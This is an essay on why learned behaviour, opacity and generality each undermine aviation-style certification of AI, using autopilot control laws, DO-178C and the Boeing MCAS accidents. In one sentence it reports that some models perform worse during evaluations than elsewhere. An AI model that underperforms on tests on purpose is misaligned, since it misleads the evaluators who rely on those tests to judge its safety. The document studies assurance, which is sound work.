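# Learned behaviour, opacity and generality as separate obstacles to certifying AI

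## How an autopilot is certified

An autopilot steers an aircraft by moving its control surfaces in response to sensor readings. Before an airliner can carry passengers with an autopilot on board, a regulator must certify the autopilot by formally finding that it meets the safety rules for a stated use. To obtain this finding, the manufacturer provides assurance, the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system before and during use. Aviation has applied assurance to software for decades, and its safety record is strong. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by an international panel of regulators called the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), gives a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years.

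Modern AI systems are hard to certify in the same way because they learn their behaviour from data, their inner workings are hard to interpret, and developers often build them for a very wide range of tasks. How much each of these properties matters depends on what the older method relied on, which a very simple autopilot can illustrate.

### A control law on one line

Take heading hold, the mode that keeps an aircraft pointing in the direction the pilot has selected. Its control law, the rule that turns measurements into a command, can be as short as this:

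$$\delta_a = k_1(\psi_{ref} - \psi) - k_2\,\phi$$

$\psi_{ref}$ is the selected heading, $\psi$ the measured heading and $\phi$ the bank angle. The output $\delta_a$ commands the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that roll the aircraft. The gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ are fixed numbers chosen by an engineer. If the nose points 10 degrees to the left of the selected heading, the first term rolls the aircraft to the right. As the bank increases, the second term offsets the first, so the aircraft settles at a bank angle proportional to the remaining error. The bank turns the nose toward the selected heading, and the wings level as the error shrinks. Designers also cap the first term so that even an error of 180 degrees produces no more than, say, 25 degrees of bank.

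Engineers call such a law analysable because they can work out on paper how the aircraft will behave under it. In a textbook model the ailerons accelerate the roll and the air damps it, $\ddot\phi = -a\dot\phi + b\,\delta_a$, while a gently banked aircraft turns at the rate $\dot\psi = g\phi/V$, where $V$ is airspeed and $g$ is gravity. Putting the control law into these two equations gives a cubic whose roots determine whether a disturbance dies out:

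$$s^3 + a s^2 + b k_2 s + b k_1 \frac{g}{V} = 0$$

By a standard test on the coefficients (the Routh–Hurwitz criterion), disturbances die out exactly when $a k_2 > k_1 g/V$. The ratio of the two sides,

$$M = \frac{a\,k_2 V}{g\,k_1},$$

is a stability margin: the factor by which $k_1$ could grow before the aircraft started to weave from side to side in widening swings. With equal gains, roll damping of 1 per second and an airspeed of 200 metres per second, $M$ is about 20. At 70 metres per second it is about 7. Real design work uses fuller models, with delays in the sensors and actuators that eat into these numbers, but the procedure is the same.

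The margin shrinks as the aircraft slows, so the calculation is useful only if the mode has a fixed minimum operating speed. The flight envelope, the approved range of speeds, altitudes and loads, sets that speed. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an applicant must show that equipment works across the full normal envelope in the flight manual, and in outside conditions such as turbulence, lightning and rain, up to a severity set by certification standards and precedent. An engineer can therefore describe an endless variety of flights with a few bounded quantities and find their worst combination. Because the control law is a straight line below its cap, checking it at a few points shows how it behaves between them.

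### From severity to a number

That analysis assumes that everything works. To account for failures, the FAA classifies failure conditions by the severity of the harm they would cause and sets a maximum average probability for each class. Severity also determines the design assurance level (DAL), the level of rigour that developers must apply to the component.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour | DAL |
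|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in workload | about 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | about 10⁻³ or less | D |
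| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no requirement | E |

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure of one in a billion from an overall goal of less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together. It assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divides $10^{-7}$ by 100.

For hardware, engineers can calculate such a number from the known failure rates of parts. In one of the FAA's examples, a fault that can go unnoticed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the second failure that would make it catastrophic occurs about once in a million flight hours, so the combined probability is $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The rule also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, however rare a manufacturer calculates that failure to be, and the FAA considers meeting the numbers to be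 part of the evidence a design needs, which may not be all of it.

Software does not wear out, so no parts catalogue lists its failure rate. It fails when particular circumstances trigger a mistake in it. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, points out that those circumstances arise at random, so it makes sense to speak of a failure rate for software. But demonstrating a rate of $10^{-9}$ by random testing would take about 114,000 years. The FAA accepts tests of every possible state for simple systems but considers them impossible or impractical for complex ones. For those it accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and removing errors in the requirements, design and code. The more severe the possible failure, the more developers must do to show that they left no mistakes in the software. Level A software is certified through this process, without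 a measured failure rate of one in a billion.

### What the process consists of

For software, that process follows a standard named DO-178C. Holloway (2015) reports in *Explicate '78* that its predecessor, DO-178B, had been the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades, and that the current edition appeared in December 2011. According to *Challenges in the Certification of Computer Vision-Based Systems for Civil Aeronautics* (Boniol, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues, 2020), the aim is to produce evidence that the software does what its requirements describe and nothing else. Much of the work goes into showing that it does nothing else.

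Developers write requirements at two levels. For heading hold, a high-level requirement might be that the autopilot turns to the selected heading by the shorter way round and never commands more than 25 degrees of bank. The low-level requirements specify the method in enough detail that a programmer has nothing left to decide. The software subtracts the measured heading from the selected one. If the result is above 180, it subtracts 360; if the result is below −180, it adds 360. It then multiplies by $k_1$, applies the bank limit, and subtracts $k_2$ times the bank angle. Developers write source code from these low-level requirements and compile it into executable code.

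Traceability connects the levels through documented links, in both directions, between each requirement and the part of the design that meets it. Following the links down reveals requirements that nobody implemented, and following them up reveals code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer had added a line that doubled $k_1$ in cold weather, for example, it would have no parent requirement, and the developer would have to justify or remove it. A link shows only that two items are related, so reviewers also check that each level is correct with respect to the one above. Boniol and colleagues list determinism as a further demand, meaning that the same input must always produce the same response. Otherwise, passing a test once would be weak evidence that the system would pass it again.

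Testers then write the tests, including the expected results, from the requirements rather than the code. If the aircraft is heading 350 degrees and the pilot selects 10, plain subtraction gives −340, which would turn the aircraft 340 degrees to the left. The requirement specifies a right turn of 20 degrees, so the test checks for that.

Structural coverage measures how much of the program's structure those tests have exercised. If the testers had used only headings between 90 and 270 degrees, no difference would exceed 180, so the lines that add or subtract 360 would never run. The measurement would reveal this gap, which means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can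 change the outcome by itself. For a check such as "mode engaged and sensor valid", Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

Lower levels require much less. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel list eleven development and verification objectives for Level D. Structural coverage and the verification of low-level requirements apply only from Level C upward.

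None of this testing estimates how often the software will fail. Rushby describes the tests under DO-178B as a local check of correctness, which differs from sampling the situations the aircraft will meet in service.

### The argument behind the paperwork

DO-178C sets objectives and leaves implicit the argument that connects them to safety, which is why Holloway set out to uncover it. For an autopilot, it comes down to something like this:

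1. **Specification premise.** Engineers have written down the intended behaviour and carried it into the design step by step.
2. **Inspection premise.** Reviewers can check the design against its requirements and find anything that should not be there.
3. **Coverage premise.** The conditions of use are bounded and known, so analysis and tests can cover them.
4. **Conclusion.** The system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

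The specification premise also requires that the behaviour engineers wrote down is safe. The FAA therefore asks developers to validate that the requirements are complete and correct, and to verify that the design meets them. The premises also support one another. A few hundred tests can represent millions of flights only because someone has read the code and knows that it contains no special case between the tested points, and because someone has defined the limits within which those points lie.

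The accident record is encouraging evidence for the argument, but it does not show how much the standards contribute. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, grant that aviation software has a good safety record but add that little is known about whether the standards are the reason. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, likewise treats the effectiveness of DO-178B as something that still needs explaining. Careful companies, conservative designs and long experience with similar aircraft could all be partly responsible. The three premises are therefore best read as the stated grounds for trusting an autopilot, since nobody has measured how much each one adds to safety.

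Each of the three properties of modern AI threatens a different premise. Learned behaviour, which is fixed by fitting parameters to data or experience rather than by written design decisions, threatens the specification premise. Opacity threatens the inspection premise, and is the degree to which a qualified reviewer with full access cannot work out from the internals why a system does what it does. Generality, the breadth of the tasks a system can perform and of the environments in which people use it, threatens the coverage premise.

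Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at two helicopter makers and an avionics company, describe much the same clash in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They write that current standards assume engineers have specified a system's behaviour explicitly, can trace it, and can verify it with deterministic tests. Machine learning strains all of these assumptions. It also weakens structural coverage as a check, because a single test can fully cover a neural network.

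### A readable system that failed: MCAS

Certification can go wrong even when an autopilot-like function is hand-written, readable and narrow. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

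MCAS followed a few fixed rules and had very little in common with a neural network. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes this logic in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The new engines tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS was Boeing's remedy, and it operated only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle exceeded a threshold that depended on the Mach number, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Once the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back. If the pilots interrupted it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again.

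On Flight 610 the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS acted on the false reading, and the flight recorder logged more than 20 automatic nose-down movements in six minutes. *Correctness by Construction* (Ladkin, 2020), a message to a system-safety mailing list, quotes another member, Dewi Daniels, who saw no evidence that the software had departed from its requirements and judged that the requirements themselves specified unsafe behaviour. A developer could have traced every line of code to a requirement, passed every requirements-based test and reached full structural coverage, and still delivered the function that brought down both aircraft.

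So the specification premise failed at the highest level, in the decision about what the function ought to do. According to the official reviews, Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond at once. The FAA's scheme allows a major failure to be about 10,000 times more probable than a catastrophic one. It also bans single points of failure for catastrophic conditions but not for major ones, so a function that one bad sensor could trigger became acceptable.

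Boeing tested its assumption about pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests moved the stabilizer directly and never simulated the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the shaking control column or the alerts about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings that the bad sensor also set off on the accident flights. Boeing's assumption was consistent with FAA guidance. Announcing the board's recommendations, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt described a gap between what the certifiers had assumed and what crews experience when several alarms go off at once.

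The requirements also changed faster than the safety analysis. Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low ones. The JATR found that the system safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the requirements, although the low-speed values arrived in Revision D and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The JATR saw no documented risk analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C. According to the NTSB, Boeing did have pilots re-evaluate the hazard in a simulator after the extension and kept the "major" classification. Boeing had also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because it expected the crew to restore the trim after each.

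Inspection also failed in practice. The JATR reported that not all requirements were traceable, that Boeing managed its assumptions separately from them, and that the description of MCAS was spread across several documents. The FAA's technical staff would not have learned from the papers they received which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, while the Boeing organisation to which it had delegated much of the work had about 1,500 people. These failures were in how the inspection was done, since a reviewer who had the whole logic could have followed it. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The coverage premise could also have been met, because a faulty sensor just after take-off is a foreseeable condition well within the envelope, and Boeing could have tested it.

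In his covering letter to the JATR's findings, the panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, drew the broader lesson that complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily ensure safety. This makes the autopilot a weaker precedent than it looks. Written requirements, readable code and a bounded task make it possible to check a system, but people still have to check it and question the assumptions that were never written down as requirements.

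Because engineers had written MCAS's behaviour down as rules, they could later find the faulty ones, rewrite them and test the aircraft again. In a review that took more than 22 months, the FAA (2020) could match each design fault to a particular piece of the logic. MCAS had relied on a single sensor, so Boeing made it use both. It had activated repeatedly while the reading stayed high, so Boeing limited it to one activation for each high-angle event. It had moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount each time, regardless of the stabilizer's position, so Boeing set a limit that always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose.

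## Three properties and how they come apart

A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, has learned behaviour, opaque internals and a very wide range of uses. The best-known AI systems combine all three properties, but a certifier has reason to treat them separately rather than as one "black box" problem, because each removes a different ground for trusting a system. Confining a trained model to one task leaves its internals unexplained, and even explaining them would not provide a written account of what the model ought to do.

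### Learned behaviour and continued learning

A system's behaviour is learned to the degree that it comes from data instead of written design decisions. One can judge this by asking why each number and rule in the finished system is as it is. An engineer can justify the 25-degree bank limit in heading hold by pointing to a requirement. The only reason anyone can give for the value of a single weight in a neural network (one of the numbers that training adjusts) is that it helped to reduce the error on the training examples. The more a system's behaviour depends on numbers like that, the more learned it is.

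The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that when a neural network learns a task, nobody writes the low-level requirements, and the trained algorithm replaces them. Engineers can still check that the onboard software implements the trained weights faithfully, but they cannot trace the weights back to the higher-level requirements.

The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which stays the same in service, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting in service (commonly called "offline" and "online" respectively). A manufacturer can put a finished version of a learned system through assurance and repeat this for every update. A system that keeps learning has no fixed version to examine, so assurance would have to cover the learning itself, which the FAA thinks may require new rules such as recurrent certification.

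Freezing the weights therefore gives the certifier a stable object to test, but there are still no low-level requirements to trace the weights to. A system can also adapt in use even though little of its behaviour is learned. If a hand-written formula adjusts one gain of an autopilot in flight, engineers have still designed nearly everything about the autopilot, including the gain's limits.

### Opacity, secrecy, complexity and chance

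Philosophers distinguish several kinds of opacity. The one relevant to the inspection premise is a qualified reviewer's inability, even with full access, to work out why a system does what it does. A practical test is to ask the reviewer what would change if a given part of the system were removed. In heading hold, the reviewer can tell that deleting the term $-k_2\,\phi$ would make the aircraft unstable. Reviewers of a large neural network can rarely answer without removing the part and testing the system.

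The words "with full access" distinguish opacity from secrecy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, classifies the difficulty of explaining outputs as a gap in scientific understanding. It classifies undisclosed training data and internal test results as information asymmetries, and notes that these would remain even if researchers closed the scientific gaps. Disclosure does not remove opacity either, since anyone can download a model with published weights and read every number in it without learning why it gave a particular answer. The FAA's staff had the opposite problem with MCAS, because its logic was simple but the description of it was spread across papers that left out important parts.

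Complexity is one cause of opacity, but a system with many parts can still be readable as long as a reviewer can understand each part on its own and then work out what the parts do together. A reviewer can easily do this for a railway timetable with 10,000 entries, because no entry changes the meaning of another. The same reviewer may be unable to do it for a 500-line program if every line can alter the data that all the others use.

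Randomness is also separate from opacity. A program that rolls a virtual die and prints the result is unpredictable, yet anyone can read how it works. A trained network with frozen weights can return the same output for the same input every time and still be unreadable. The FAA's roadmap describes learned AI as fixed and deterministic, but a few pages later calls for testing tools that suit the "stochastic nature of AI". Both descriptions can be right if the randomness is in the training, which often starts from random weights and shuffles the examples. Two training runs then produce different networks, either of which may be repeatable. Language models usually also pick each next word at random, according to probabilities the network computes. The code for the random pick takes a few readable lines, and a developer can switch it off, but how the network computes the probabilities is opaque.

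### Generality, capability and autonomy

A rough measure of a system's generality is how many separate standards of success its tasks require and how many quantities are needed to describe its conditions of use. Heading hold needs one standard and a handful of quantities, such as speed, altitude and load. An assistant that translates letters, writes software and summarises contracts needs a different standard for each job, and its developer cannot list all the jobs in advance.

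Researchers disagree about how finely to grade the generality of AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, reports that Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general, and that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this as too coarse and proposed five levels. A system at the highest level can do every human cognitive task in every domain. A graded scale suits certification better because the coverage premise weakens gradually as a system's uses multiply.

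However, their scale counts only tasks that a system has mastered, and *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) likewise describes generality as performing well across a broad range of tasks. Both leave out tasks that a system does badly but people still use it for, and these matter to a regulator. If people ask a chatbot for medical advice and it answers badly, someone still has to test it on medicine. Breadth should include any task that a system will attempt and people will rely on it to do.

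Capability can be high where generality is low. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill at a specific task from broad ability, and a chess program that beats every human player has great skill at chess but very little broad ability. Autonomy is separate too. An autopilot can fly for hours without anyone approving its commands, while a language model that only answers questions leaves every action to its user. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) uses both ideas in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a paper for a conference of regulators. EASA grades systems from level 0, which only gathers and analyses information, to level 3, which may operate with little or no human intervention. It separately asks for a declared operational domain, which covers where the system may be used.

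AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, falls between narrow and general by the measure above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models of this type as general-purpose because developers can adapt them to predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind, or design cyclic peptides. A chatbot user would probably call them narrow. They can do several tasks, but a biochemist could list those tasks and describe a correct answer to each.

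### The eight combinations

Cutting each property into yes and no gives eight combinations.

| Example | Learned | Opaque | General | Premises under threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical autopilot | no | no | no | none |
| Fitted scorecard or small decision tree | yes | no | no | specification |
| Obfuscated hand-written code | no | yes | no | inspection |
| Operating system | no | no | yes | coverage |
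| Narrow image classifier | yes | yes | no | specification, inspection |
| Sprawling legacy platform | no | yes | yes | inspection, coverage |
| No convincing example | yes | no | yes | specification, coverage |
| Large language model | yes | yes | yes | all three |

For a scorecard, imagine an airline that wants to replace fuel pumps before they fail. It has records of thousands of pumps, each with three yes-or-no signs: strong vibration ($x_1$), more than 4,000 hours in service ($x_2$) and metal particles in the filter ($x_3$). An analyst fits a standard formula for the probability $p$ that a pump fails before its next check:

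$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3.0 + 1.1\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 1.6\,x_3$$

Dividing the last three coefficients by 0.5 and rounding turns them into 2, 1 and 3 points. If the airline replaces a pump at 4 points, which corresponds to a risk of about 27%, a reviewer can check all eight combinations of signs and state the whole system in one sentence: replace the pump if there are metal particles and at least one other sign. The behaviour is learned, because the reason metal particles earn three points is in the records and not in any requirement, but it is still easy to understand.

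Inspecting such a system can also reveal that it has learned something wrong. Suppose mechanics had already removed the weakest old pumps from the fleet. The remaining old pumps would look unusually reliable, and the fitted model might subtract a point from the risk score for long service. A reviewer who saw the minus sign would know that something was wrong, even though no written requirement forbade it.

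Obfuscated code can be opaque without being learned or general. A programmer can take the heading-hold software, give every variable a meaningless name, replace simple sums with tangled equivalents and scatter the steps across hundreds of jumps, all without changing a single output. The requirements still exist and the task is as narrow as before, but a reviewer could no longer spot an extra line that doubled a gain in cold weather. This is more than secrecy, because if the programmer's clean copy is lost, a reviewer with full access to everything that remains still can't follow the code.

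An operating system, which manages a computer's memory, files and devices, supports programs that its developers have never heard of. Engineers wrote its code and can read it part by part if the system is small and well organised. Its generality is more limited than a language model's, because it provides a fixed list of services and leaves the use of them to others. A developer can specify exactly what happens when a program asks to open a file, but not everything that people will do with the open file, so a certifier who approves the service does not thereby approve all its uses.

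The narrow image classifier might look for cracks in photographs of one type of turbine blade, taken by one camera under one lamp. Its conditions of use would fit on half a page, even though each photograph contains millions of pixels. Its weights come from training, and the FAA describes network weights as often inscrutable to human review. A legacy platform, such as an airline booking system that programmers have patched for forty years, can be opaque even though none of its behaviour was learned from data. A programmer can understand each line on its own, but the people who wrote the code have retired, the documentation describes an older version, and a change to the fare rules may cause errors in the baggage charges that nobody can explain.

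The three examples with a single "yes" are the main evidence that the properties are separable. The scorecard is only learned, the obfuscated code is only opaque, and the operating system is only general, so none of the properties implies another. Two of them together may still imply the third. The row for systems that are learned and general but not opaque has no example, so perhaps anything both learned and general must be opaque.

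### Looking for a readable general learner

The simplest candidate is an old kind of language model that counts words. It estimates the chance that a word $w$ follows the words $u$ and $v$ as

$$P(w \mid u, v) = \frac{\text{count}(u\,v\,w)}{\text{count}(u\,v)}$$

Suppose a model predicts the next word from counts in its training text. If "cleared to" appears 1,000 times and "land" follows it 700 times, the model gives "land" a probability of 0.7. All its behaviour comes from data, and a reviewer can find the exact counts behind each prediction. The model will continue a text on any subject, but it performs hardly any tasks and cannot reliably answer a question or translate a sentence.

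Another design stores a large collection of solved problems and answers a new one by copying the solution to the most similar one. The explanation for any answer is the old case it came from. The answers depend on how the system measures similarity. Counting shared words is easy to understand but cannot distinguish "the pump damaged the valve" from "the valve damaged the pump". A measure good enough to serve many tasks would probably itself be a trained network, which would make the system opaque again.

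Symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules, may be the best hope for a system that is learned but not opaque. Draft technical guidance that EASA (2026) opened for comment now covers it alongside machine learning. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about that draft, EASA does not treat such systems as traditional hand-written programs, because a reasoning engine makes its own inferences from the stored knowledge. If a symbolic system's rules were learned, a reviewer could still follow the chain of rules behind any one answer. With millions of rules, though, the system as a whole would be opaque, because the reviewer could not foresee which chains the next thousand questions would set off.

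None of these is convincing, but the word-counting model comes close enough to show that the combination involves no contradiction. There are two possible reasons for the lack of a good example. General competence may require so many interacting details that no readable description of it exists, whoever or whatever produces it. Or readable solutions may exist, but current training methods may fail to find them because they reward accuracy and not clarity. The legacy platform fits the first explanation, because people wrote every line of it and still lost track of how the whole system worked. The well-organised operating system gives some support to the second, because careful division into parts kept a broad system readable. However, an operating system only has to provide a fixed list of services, so it is weak evidence about a system that has to give legal advice and debug software. Which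 explanation is right matters for interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained model's behaviour in terms of its internal computation. Interpretability could fill the empty row if the second is right, but would meet a hard limit if the first is.

### Two borderline cases

Engineers took numbers from data long before machine learning. The heading-hold analysis used a roll damping $a$ and an aileron effectiveness $b$, and a real project might obtain both by fitting the model of the aircraft to wind-tunnel measurements of roll rate $\dot\phi_i$, aileron angle $\delta_i$ and roll acceleration $\ddot\phi_i$:

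$$\min_{a,\,b}\ \sum_i \left(\ddot\phi_i + a\,\dot\phi_i - b\,\delta_i\right)^2$$

If a computer then calculates the gains $k_1$ and $k_2$ from the results, the coefficients of the control law come from data, so the autopilot is learned, but only slightly. The form of the equation comes from physics, each number has a meaning, and an engineer knows roughly what value to expect. Most importantly, engineers can write a requirement for the fitted numbers. At 70 metres per second, the stability margin $M$ was about 7. If the measurements leave the damping uncertain by 20%, the margin could be as low as 5.7, which still satisfies a requirement that it never fall below, say, 4. Nobody can write a comparable requirement for a single weight in a model that has a million of them.

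The difference between the two is a matter of degree. Engineers could add correction terms to the equation until it matched every fluctuation in the data, but with each addition the coefficients would lose some of their physical meaning. The newest collision-avoidance logic for airliners falls somewhere between the two, since it uses risk models developed through machine learning, according to the FAA.

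In the second case, a language model produces the heading-hold software from the written requirements. Training shaped the model, but nobody fitted the program itself to flight data, and a reviewer can compare each line with the requirement it implements. If the reviewer does so, the program counts as designed, and its origin matters no more than a human programmer's education. The FAA similarly holds companies responsible for their products regardless of how they created them. EASA suggests that a tool may need no approval of its own if people fully and independently verify its output, but that it should meet a standard that matches the risk if they rely on the output without that check.

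The answer changes if the model writes a million lines and the developer only runs some tests. Many decisions in the program would then have no reason that anyone had written down or examined. This leaves the same gap in the specification premise as learned weights do, even though the product is ordinary code. A human team that writes software without requirements can leave this gap too, so the premise can fail for a system that was not learned.

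### Who lists the properties separately

Several official documents describe the three difficulties under separate headings, some more carefully than others. In its chapter on technical challenges, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* first says that training objectives capture only part of what developers intend. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word when the real aim is a helpful and accurate product. The chapter then discusses outputs that researchers cannot reliably explain, and finally evaluation, where uses are so diverse that it is very hard to design tests that anticipate every failure. These problems correspond closely to learned behaviour, opacity and generality, though the match is loosest for generality because the report discusses it together with other weaknesses of testing, such as flawed benchmarks and models that perform worse during an evaluation than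 elsewhere. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had already discussed the breadth of uses and the lack of insight into internals separately. It used language as its example of breadth, since people speak thousands of languages and assuring a model's safety in all of them is very challenging.

EASA also treats the three properties separately. It notes that developers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level, and it covers explainability and the declared operational domain under other headings. It adds that its themes are most useful when regulators consider them together. According to the blog post on EASA's draft guidance, the agency limits its scope to systems built for specific jobs and places artificial general intelligence outside what it can certify at present. The post also lists large language models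 as covered by the draft, so EASA seems to exclude only a hypothetical system that could do anything.

Other writers draw fewer distinctions among the three properties. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) traces the shortcomings of existing standards to a single change, from development driven by requirements to development driven by data. The FAA's roadmap attributes the loss of traceability partly to the fact that nothing beyond inputs and outputs can account for a learned system's internal dynamics. This conflates learned behaviour with opacity. The pump scorecard shows the difference, because its internals are plain but its points still have no parent requirement. In *When code isn’t law*, Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) write that regulators cannot directly analyse, specify or audit deep-learning systems, and connect these limits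 with behaviour that emerges from training instead of intentional design. They still think the aviation model of oversight by an expert agency is worth adapting.

### Whether the properties are bound together

There is a good argument for treating the three properties as a single problem. On this view, scorecards and obfuscated autopilots are curiosities, and the three properties have a common cause in the systems that worry regulators. Broad competence in practice requires learning, because a designer who writes rules by hand must foresee the situations they apply to, and the number of situations grows exponentially with the number of features. Just 30 yes-or-no features allow more than a billion combinations. Hand-written systems therefore stayed narrow or brittle, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits deep learning with success at tasks where rule-based methods had failed.

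Learning on that scale makes a system opaque. The same report describes models with billions or trillions of parameters that represent information across many neurons, so researchers struggle to find which part produces which behaviour. If generality requires learning, and large-scale learning makes systems opaque, a regulator who asks for a general system with readable internals may be asking for something nobody can build. Every system of interest would then be in the last row of the table, and the table would be correct but of little use.

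This is probably right about today's leading models. The examples show only that the three properties are separable in concept, not that engineers can separate them in practice. The conceptual distinction is still useful for diagnosis, because even a perfect solution to one problem would leave the others in place, however strongly a common cause links them. Suppose researchers could read a language model perfectly. They would know what it does with a question about drug doses and why, but they would still need a standard for the right answer, and they would still face an endless supply of other questions. Suppose instead that someone wrote a complete specification of good behaviour. Reviewers would still have to find out whether the model meets it.

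Breadth may require learning, but a learned system can still be narrow, as the turbine-blade classifier is. Developers can already build narrower systems, whereas making a broad one transparent is still a research problem. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described it as unclear whether interpreting the inner structure of general-purpose models could guarantee safety, because those models spread information across so many neurons.

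## Behaviour learned from data

In conventional software development, engineers start from a general aim and write down increasingly detailed decisions, down to the code. When they train a system instead, they don't write down the more detailed decisions. They could do so by hand for some functions, but people mostly turn to neural networks for functions that nobody knows how to specify in that detail.

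### From "stay level" to "detect the runway"

The aim "stay level" is vague, but engineers can make it measurable. Suppose they require that after a gust banks the aircraft by 10 degrees, the bank falls below 1 degree within 8 seconds and never swings past level. If the autopilot moves the ailerons in proportion to the bank, $\delta_a = -k\phi$, the roll model from the heading-hold example becomes

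$$\ddot\phi + a\dot\phi + bk\,\phi = 0$$

If the roll damping $a$ is 1 per second and the aileron effectiveness $b$ is 1 per second squared, the aircraft swings past level when $k$ is above $a^2/4b = 0.25$ and takes longer than 8 seconds when $k$ is below about 0.244. An engineer who picks 0.247 can defend the choice in degrees and seconds, and a reviewer can redo the calculation.

A camera-based landing aid is much harder to specify. It calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in an image, so it must first find the runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) treats this task as locating a single type of object in a picture. The high-level requirement is simply to draw a box around the runway. The low-level requirements would have to tell a programmer what to do with a few million pixel values, and every attempt runs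 into exceptions. A rule that runways are grey fails in snow. A rule that looks for two long edges converging toward the horizon also picks out roads and canals. Requiring painted stripes at the runway's threshold excludes most roads, but it also excludes runways whose paint has worn away.

Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, argue that this difficulty is to be expected. If engineers could split the problem into smaller ones, they could program each one by hand. They use a network because that approach has failed, so the functions they give to networks generally have no low-level requirements. On this account, the requirements are missing because of the function, and only indirectly because of the network. If someone trained a network to keep an aircraft's wings level, an engineer could still write the low-level requirements afterwards.

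Since low-level requirements are whatever suffices to write the code, Aravantinos and Diehl suggest replacing them with three things that together determine the trained network. These are the training dataset, the architecture (the sequence of operations the network performs), and the learning configuration, which includes everything else that influences training, down to the random seed and the versions of the software and hardware.

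A reviewer can learn what a heading hold program will do by reading its low-level requirements. If the program is instead a network trained on 50,000 labelled photographs, the reviewer can reproduce it from the photographs and the training script, but still can't predict what it will do with the next photograph.

The closest thing to a written intention in the learning configuration is the loss function, a formula for how wrong an answer is. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the examples small. A common choice for boxes compares the predicted box $\hat B$ with the correct box $B$:

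$$L = 1 - \frac{\text{area}(B \cap \hat B)}{\text{area}(B \cup \hat B)}$$

Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall. A prediction 10 pixels too far to the right shares 3,000 pixels with it, out of the 5,000 the two boxes cover together, so the loss is 0.4. A prediction 25 pixels too high has the same overlap and the same loss. During a landing, the first error could lead the aircraft toward the edge of the runway, while the second could distort its estimate of height or distance. The formula weighs them equally, and unless someone reviews it as they would a requirement, that weighting will not have been a deliberate choice.

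The examples contain the rest of the specification, so they need similar scrutiny. A mislabelled photograph acts like a wrong requirement, and a 1% error rate in 50,000 labels means 500 such mistakes. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes EASA objectives stating that applicants should document quality requirements for all training, testing and verification data, and check the data against them throughout. The paper also proposes a score for how well the recorded data support each sample. Low scores reveal gaps in coverage, but the method does not establish every aspect of data quality.

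Tracing data to requirements is harder than tracing code. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that every photograph in an urban dataset would trace to the requirement "recognize obstacles in urban context", so the requirement doesn't justify including any particular photograph. They propose an intermediate document, a domain coverage model, that splits the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each photograph is then justified by the part it covers. For runways, the parts might include wet surfaces, night lighting and worn paint.

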